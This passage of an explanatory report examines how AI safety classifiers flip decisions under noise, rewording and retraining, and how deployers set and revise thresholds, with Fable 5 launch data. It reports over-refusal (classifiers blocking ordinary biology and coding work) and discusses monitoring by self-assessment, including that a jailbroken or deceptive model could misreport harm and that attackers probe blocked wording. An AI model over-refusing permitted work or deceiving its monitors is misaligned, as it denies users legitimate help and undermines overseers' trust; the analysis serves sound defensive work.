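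Verdict changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the error rates. In Amharic, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed 11.1% of its verdicts, but its false-positive rate and its catch rate each rose by less than two points. Averages over many instructions also hide extreme cases. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps in one hotel request, but 92% after the request was translated into Turkish.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most stable guard, changing at most one of its 3,660 verdicts in any condition, because it judged the actions without using the user's instruction. Removing the instruction entirely changed none of its verdicts. This worked well on this benchmark, but it could fail when an action is safe only because the user asked for it.

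### Retraining

A classifier's decisions can also change when its developer trains it again on the same data. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) use the term predictive multiplicity for conflicting predictions on individual items from models that perform about equally well. On a dataset used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of people.

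Accuracy limits how often two such models can disagree. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one must be wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of items can therefore disagree on at most 20% of items.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, applied the idea to classifiers of toxic text. They trained one classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. They did the same with a second classifier and kept 16 of 20 versions. They define arbitrariness as the share of texts on which at least two versions disagree:

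| Classifier | Versions | Arbitrariness | Average disagreement between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ToxiGen, a set of mostly implicit hate speech | 35 | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Jigsaw, a set of online comments | 16 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Adding more versions can raise arbitrariness but never lower it, so part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may come from comparing 35 versions with 16. The test texts were also difficult. The published ToxiGen model was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four test sets, which left a lot of room for the versions to disagree.

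On a typical disputed text, about 14% of the ToxiGen versions gave a different decision from the other 86%. A fair coin would split them evenly, so Gomez and colleagues' comparison of an arbitrary decision to a judge flipping a coin is too strong for most of these texts. A person whose post comes down because of one seed still has a reason to complain, since an equally accurate version would probably have left it up.

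The disagreements also affected groups unequally. With the ToxiGen classifier, arbitrariness was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% for misogynist or misandrist ones. With the Jigsaw classifier, it was more than twice as high for racist texts as for misogynist or misandrist ones. Versions disagreed more about texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed about some that the annotators had all labeled the same way.

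Newer language models have the same problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that a model's overall harmfulness can change with the random seed used for fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

Two models that make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5 can disagree at other thresholds. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) describes two models that perform almost equally well and make the same yes-or-no predictions, yet one gives an example a risk of 9.3% and the other gives it 40.0%. At a threshold of 0.2, only the second model would flag that example. Deployers who use low thresholds for severe harms should therefore compare model versions at those thresholds.

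### A test procedure

A deployer can measure each source of instability separately:

1. Score a random sample of traffic to find out what share falls near the threshold. Then add more items from that region, because a random sample will contain few.
2. Score every item several times without changing it, using the same temperature, batching and hardware as the live service. This gives the noise floor.
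3. Change the spacing, reword the items and translate them. Have a person check that the meaning stayed the same, and compare the flip rates with the noise floor.
4. Retrain the classifier with several seeds. A deployer who uses someone else's model can compare the old and new versions at each update.
5. If a model labels the outcomes, have it label identical answers more than once.
6. For each source, plot the flip rate against the distance from the threshold, and multiply it by the share of traffic at that distance.

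An invented result for one source might look like this:

| Distance from the threshold | Share of traffic | Flip rate between two runs | Changed decisions per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.02 | 0.1% | 40% | 400 |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.2% | 10% | 200 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 1.7% | 1% | 170 |
| Over 0.2 | 98% | 0.01% | 98 |

Here, most of the flips happen within 0.05 of the threshold, as we would expect from random noise. If the flip rate stays high further away, the classifier is probably reacting to something irrelevant, such as the language or a particular word.

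For thresholds close to 0 or 1, it is better to measure distance in logits (log-odds). Scores of 0.001 and 0.019 are both 0.009 away from a threshold of 0.01, but the odds of harm at 0.001 are about a tenth of the odds at the threshold, while the odds at 0.019 are only about twice as high as at the threshold.

### Remedies and what they cost

Averaging four runs takes four times as much computing and, as shown above, halves the number of changed decisions. It helps only with noise that differs from run to run. If a guard scores a particular phrase too high in every run, the average will also be too high.

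Combining several retrained versions can reduce the effect of the seed. If 14% of versions decide differently from the rest on a text, two single versions disagree 24% of the time, while two majority votes of five versions each disagree only about 4% of the time. But the service then has to run five models on every request, and votes on evenly split texts remain unstable.

Software that gives a request the same result whatever batch it is in removes one source of variation, and setting the sampling temperature to 0 removes another if the model would otherwise sample. Neither makes decisions more accurate, so a request that scores 0.501 by accident will get the same refusal every time.

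A review band makes it much less likely that noise alone turns an answer into a refusal. Suppose the band extends two standard deviations of the noise on each side of the threshold. A request would then have to score below the band on one run and above it on another, which happens at most 0.1% of the time. In the first example, with noise of 0.02, the band would run from 0.46 to 0.54 and send 8,000 of every million requests to review. Requests near its edges would still move in and out of review, and inconsistent reviewers would add noise. If costs already justify a wider band, this protection requires no extra review.

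A system that repeatedly rescores a conversation or an account can use separate thresholds for starting and ending a block. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) takes this approach to monitoring AI agents, using a score where lower is worse. A warning starts at 85 or below and ends only at 88 or above. After the most serious alarm, a person has to restart the agent.

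The same method could stop a chat service from switching back and forth. Suppose a block starts at a harm score of 0.50 and ends below 0.44, with noise of 0.02. A blocked conversation with a true score of 0.50 then has only about a 0.1% chance of reopening on each turn, compared with 50% under a single threshold of 0.50. But noise can start a long block. A conversation with a true score of 0.47 has a 7% chance of being blocked on each turn, and the block then lasts about 15 turns on average. Separate thresholds don't help with a request that the system scores only once.

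Another option is to move the threshold to a range where few requests score. *Adaptive KDE for Real-Time Thresholding* (2026) does this when screening for financial crime, by placing thresholds in the valleys of the score distribution. If a fifth as many requests score near the new threshold, about a fifth as many decisions will change when scores shift slightly. The new threshold may balance harmful answers against needless refusals less well, though. If the best balance is at 0.30 and the nearest valley is at 0.40, the system will answer some requests scoring between the two that it should refuse.

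Training can make the scores themselves more consistent. Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all paraphrases of an answer a similar score. When they used the average score as the target, the guards changed their verdicts less often, but mainly because they rated more answers as safe, and accuracy fell. With a more cautious target, flip rates (averaged equally over the three score ranges) fell by 44% to 81%, and accuracy rose by one to three points for five of the six guards.

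The improvement didn't always carry over to new styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. Among answers with low harm scores, the flip rate rose for three of the six guards, for example from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian. Most ordinary traffic scores low, so those three guards could become less stable overall if users write in unfamiliar styles.

Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling reduced flip rates among answers with scores in the middle range, from 50% to 3% for ShieldGemma. Scaling doesn't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5, so the rate fell only because confident, stable answers moved into that range.

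Training on pairs of prompts that look alike but deserve different decisions could teach a guard where the boundary is, provided the labels are right. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found that an English benchmark had labelled some harmless prompts as harmful, and these errors made its guard's miss rate look worse than it was. Training on such labels would put the boundary in the wrong place.

Training for wider margins can also reduce accuracy. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained a language model to prefer its chosen token more strongly, so that batching would change fewer tokens. On maths problems, this cut changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and larger margins lowered it more. If batching is the only concern, changing the software is better where possible, since it removed every change in Kadadekar's test without retraining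 the model.

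## Choosing the action and revising it in service

A deployer can do many things with a flagged request besides refusing it. This table runs roughly from mild to severe:

| Action | What a harmless user notices after a false positive |
|---|---|
| Log the exchange for review | Nothing, though a person may read it |
| Show sources of help | A message beside the answer |
| Answer with limits | An answer without some of the detail |
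| Offer an alternative | No direct answer, but help with something related |
| Fall back to a weaker model | A full answer that may be worse |
| Refuse | No answer |
| End the session | No answer, and the work so far is lost |
| Restrict the account | Later requests fail too |

Safe completions answer with limits, and ALTSTEER, the steering method described earlier, adds alternatives to refusals. Anthropic uses a milder action for self-harm. When a classifier on Claude.ai detects signs of suicidal thoughts, the site directs the user to support. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, which would be a bad mistake if each flag led to a refusal, but showing a novelist a message about a helpline does little harm.

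### Why a milder action allows a lower threshold

Under the expected-cost rule, a lower cost for a false positive means a lower threshold. But milder actions usually prevent less harm as well, which pushes the threshold back up. If an action costs a harmless user c and prevents an amount h of harm when the request is harmful, it beats doing nothing when the probability of harm p satisfies:

p ≥ c / (c + h)

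With several actions available, the deployer compares each one with the next milder one, using the extra cost and the extra harm prevented. In this invented example, a successful misuse costs 100:

| Action | Cost to a harmless user | Harm prevented | Use when the chance of harm is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log for review | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Fall back | 0.2 | 90 | 0.25% |
| Refuse | 1 | 100 | 7.4% |
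| Suspend the account | 20 | 150 | 28% |

Suspension prevents more than 100 because it also stops later requests. If refusal were the only option, its threshold would be 1/101, or about 1%. The system would then answer a request with a 0.5% chance of harm in full and refuse one with a 3% chance. Adding a weaker model as a fallback makes the system stricter with the first request and more lenient with the second, because the weaker model answers both.

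How much harm a fallback model prevents depends on how much weaker it is than the original model and how well it resists attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

The right setting also depends on who acts on the flag. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety API in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The API's helpline setting raises fewer alerts, even when a user passes on a report about someone else. That works if a counsellor is already talking to the user, but it is risky for a service that relies on the API to alert its staff to these messages.

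### Claude Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers stricter than it wanted them to be in the long run, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. It later explained that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

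Fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An average of 5% could mean that every user meets a fallback in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 meets one in every session. For people asking about biology, the experience was closer to the second case. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a fallback triggered by the question "What is protein?" in launch week. The same question got a normal answer by the time the article came out, which could reflect an unannounced update or variation between runs.

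An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives the best outside figures. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
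| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, but that rate depends on the choice of subjects and can't be used to estimate how often they block ordinary traffic. The tester also highlights that the classifiers blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence that they block nearly all high-school biology is much stronger, since they blocked all 15 questions, which is compatible with a true rate no lower than about 78%.

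The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a flag produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. The tester warns that one such error can halt a larger job involving several agents. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) also mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through a task. A fallback with a loss of 0.2 in a chat window might have a loss of 5 in an automated job, and a threshold chosen for chat would then be far too low for the automated job.

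### Hidden limits on AI development work

Fable 5 had another safeguard that users couldn't see. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the description of it in the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests and safeguards. If a request was about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal state or applying a small amount of extra training. It would do this without using a fallback or notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

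After a backlash from researchers, Anthropic apologised within days and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Its explanation, which Willison also reproduces, is that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn where it triggers, so the developer has to make it robust. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives, because attackers get no signal when it triggers. Making the safeguard visible should therefore cause more false positives, although Anthropic's statement gives no estimate of how many.

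The hidden version had a drawback that its false-positive rate doesn't measure. A user who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened can't appeal, choose another model or discount the result, and may blame their own work for the failure. Anthropic would also have heard about few of its mistakes, because users didn't know there was anything to report. If 0.03% of requests were affected, a service with a million requests a day would weaken 300 answers and receive almost no complaints to help it find the mistakes among them.

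### The safety margin

On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

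Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company accepts such errors. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this region the safety margin. The margin reduces misses, including those that small jailbreaks would otherwise cause. Suppose harmful requests score at least 0.6 and a rewording trick lowers scores by up to 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 would miss many of the reworded requests, while a threshold of 0.4 would catch them all but also trigger on harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.6.

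Anthropic judged that the Amazon bypass fell within the margin because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the attacker gained little. If so, the new classifier prevented little direct harm, and its main benefit may have been helping to end the export controls. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A miss rate that counts every bypass equally doesn't reflect these differences.

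### Fewer biology fallbacks

On 7 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the several weeks of work behind the update. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates permitted content from restricted content, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses. After consulting experts, it produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

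So this was more than a change of threshold. Suppose the threshold in the running example starts at the low setting, which flags 10% of harmless requests and catches 99% of harmful ones. Raising it enough to cut false alarms by 85% lowers the false-positive rate to 1.5%, but it also lowers the catch rate to about 92%, so the number of harmful requests missed each day rises from 10 to 75. A better classifier can avoid these extra misses.

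Anthropic gave no miss rate, so readers can't tell whether this one did. It said only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Like a refusal rate, the 85% figure counts correct and mistaken decisions together. For an earlier classifier that detects questions about nuclear weapons, Anthropic reported a catch rate of 94.8% and no false positives on synthetic data. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the test items were harmful. That share is far higher than in real traffic, but readers could at least see how often the classifier missed harm and how often it flagged harmless questions.

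Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under this definition, blocking a virology student's harmless question is not a false positive if the policy covers all of virology, though it would be if every blocked harmless request counted. A company could therefore report fewer false positives by widening its policy, without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

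### How outsiders can tell a new threshold from a new classifier

An outsider can send the same prompts before and after an update, several times each to allow for noise. If the company only raised the threshold, prompts can only move from blocked to answered. A prompt that was reliably answered before and is reliably blocked afterwards shows that the scores themselves changed.

The MMLU test would suit this, since its author describes the scripts as reproducible. At launch, four virology questions passed and no high-school biology question did. If some school questions now pass and one of those four is blocked, the order of the scores has changed, which moving a single threshold can't do. If school questions pass and the virology results stay the same, the classifier has probably improved, but the evidence is weaker because the 11 blocked virology questions might have had the highest scores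 all along.

The remaining possibility is a change of policy. If trainers relabel school biology as permitted, a classifier can stop flagging it without getting any better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Anthropic changed the policy and the classifier together, so even a careful before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed. Outsiders also can't easily measure how many harmful requests the classifier misses, because they would need realistic requests for help with weapons. Testing it with virology coursework is safer, but only shows whether the classifier still covers the subject.

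### The September release and vetted access

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity safety margin because the model was better at hacking, yet it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Data Science Dojo puts the reductions at 60% for cybersecurity and 85% for biology. The biology figure matches the August figure, so it probably refers to the same update rather than a further reduction.

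Comparing two versions of one model can show how much safeguards lower performance. Fable 5.1, the version with the safeguards, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the unrestricted model solves 90% of the tasks that the classifiers divert and the fallback model solves 60% of them, diverting a task lowers its chance of success by 30 percentage points on average. A loss of 5.1 points would then mean that the classifiers diverted about 17% of all tasks. That rate is far higher than most users would see, but it may be realistic for programmers.

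Anthropic offers people with a professional need access with different safeguards. At the June launch, a small group of cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity restrictions lifted. The later Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Vetting lowers the base rate of misuse in the group, which justifies a higher threshold. Each remaining false positive also matters more, because the broad classifiers disrupt these users' work the most.

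Vetting is the weak point in exempting trusted users from blocking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. An exemption from blocking is easier to defend if the system still scores and records the traffic, because someone can then check whether the trust was justified.

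### Assessing a conversation after the answer

Logging is mild enough to use a very low threshold, provided that each assessment takes little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. The model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

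At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't fall if self-assessment misses a kind of misuse that the classifier also misses.

A false-positive rate of 1% would also be too high for most stronger actions. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, self-assessment would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, describes how Anthropic gets more information from such flags. Each night the system groups them by customer, and accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team.

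Grouping flags by account helps a great deal if false flags are independent. An account with 100 harmless conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, would get five or more flags on only 0.3% of days. An account with 20 harmful conversations a day would average about 16 flags. But false flags cluster among people who do unusual work. A security researcher whose 100 harmless conversations a day each have a 10% chance of a flag would reach five on 98% of days. Anthropic can add a note to the assessment instruction that a customer has permission to test a particular system, so that Claude flags only attacks on other targets. Without the note, a rule that suspended accounts at five flags would suspend these customers.

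Ifeng also reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model. It improved with model size. Across four models tested at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. It works much less well as a live filter. When Anthropic tried blocking based on its results, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Ifeng attributes this to attackers being able to see which wording was blocked and try another.

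In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) raises a different problem, that a prompt which persuades a model to help with something harmful may also persuade it that nothing harmful happened. A small external classifier understands less, but the conversation hasn't influenced it the way it has the model. The 54% could reflect either problem. O'Shei expects companies to keep external controls alongside self-assessment, which seems right, especially since a future model that deceives its users could also deceive in its reports. Still, Zhang and colleagues say that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Ifeng gives the example of one API customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

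### Changing a live threshold

A deployer can first run the new threshold silently, recording what it would do while the old one stays in force. Suppose a service with 7,000,000 requests a week wants to lower its refusal threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Only requests that score between the two would get a different decision. If there are 21,000 of these a week, and people label a random 300 and find 6 harmful, the estimated harmful share is 2%. The change would then catch about 420 more harmful requests a week and refuse about 20,600 more harmless ones, or 49 for each extra catch. With only 6 harmful examples, the true number of harmless refusals per extra catch could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 134. The deployer can compare that range with how much worse they think it is to miss a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one.

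If the classifier has changed along with the threshold, some requests will go from refused to answered and others from answered to refused. People should label a sample of each group. A silent run can't show how attackers will respond, so the deployer needs to keep measuring after the new threshold takes effect.

Deployers have to keep sampling requests on both sides of the threshold. Reviewing flagged requests reveals false positives, but finding misses requires a large sample of unflagged ones. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) shows why the sample must be large. A language model had labelled conversations between programmers as toxic or non-toxic, and a second check had raised no doubts about 122,883 of them. The researchers reviewed 5,000 of these and found 4 toxic conversations among the 4,800 labelled non-toxic, and 7 harmless ones among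 the 200 labelled toxic. The 4 misses give a rate of 0.08%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.21%. If nearly all of the 122,883 were labelled non-toxic, between about 30 and 260 toxic conversations were missed. Deployers can find misses faster by reviewing more unflagged items that score just below the threshold, as long as they weight the results by how common such scores are.

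Appeals are cheaper to collect than labels, but they are a skewed record of errors. They provide almost no evidence about misses, and many people who get a mistaken refusal leave without appealing. Appeals are mainly useful for comparing groups. If users win 20 appeals per 100,000 requests in English and 400 per 100,000 in Ukrainian, something is probably wrong with the Ukrainian scores, even though neither figure is a false-positive rate. A deployer should also check whether one group finds it harder to appeal.

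The deployer should also track the share of traffic flagged in each category and language, because the overall rate can hide a change in one of them. If Hindi makes up 1% of traffic and its flag rate rises from 1% to 5%, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.04%. Test sets can hide such problems too. In *SITO*, language models wrote all the test cases, and the API caught about 90% of the harmful cases written by the two main families of models but only 67.9% of those written by a third. The paper recommends measuring false positives on a sample of the platform's own traffic. The deployer should also check what share of the traffic from each source receives a score. On Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, the biological-weapons classifiers had never scored any traffic, so monitoring for a sudden drop would not have revealed the gap, but a list of every source and the share of its traffic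 scored could have.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for the decision. A useful record names the person who approved the change and gives the date, the old and new thresholds, and the classifier and policy versions. It also includes the labelled samples and the number of wrong refusals the approver accepted for each extra harmful case caught. Where possible, the deployer should change the policy, the classifier and the threshold one at a time, so that a jump in complaints has one likely cause. The record should state in advance what result would justify reversing the change, such as more than 60 wrong refusals per extra catch after a month, and who has the authority to reverse it.
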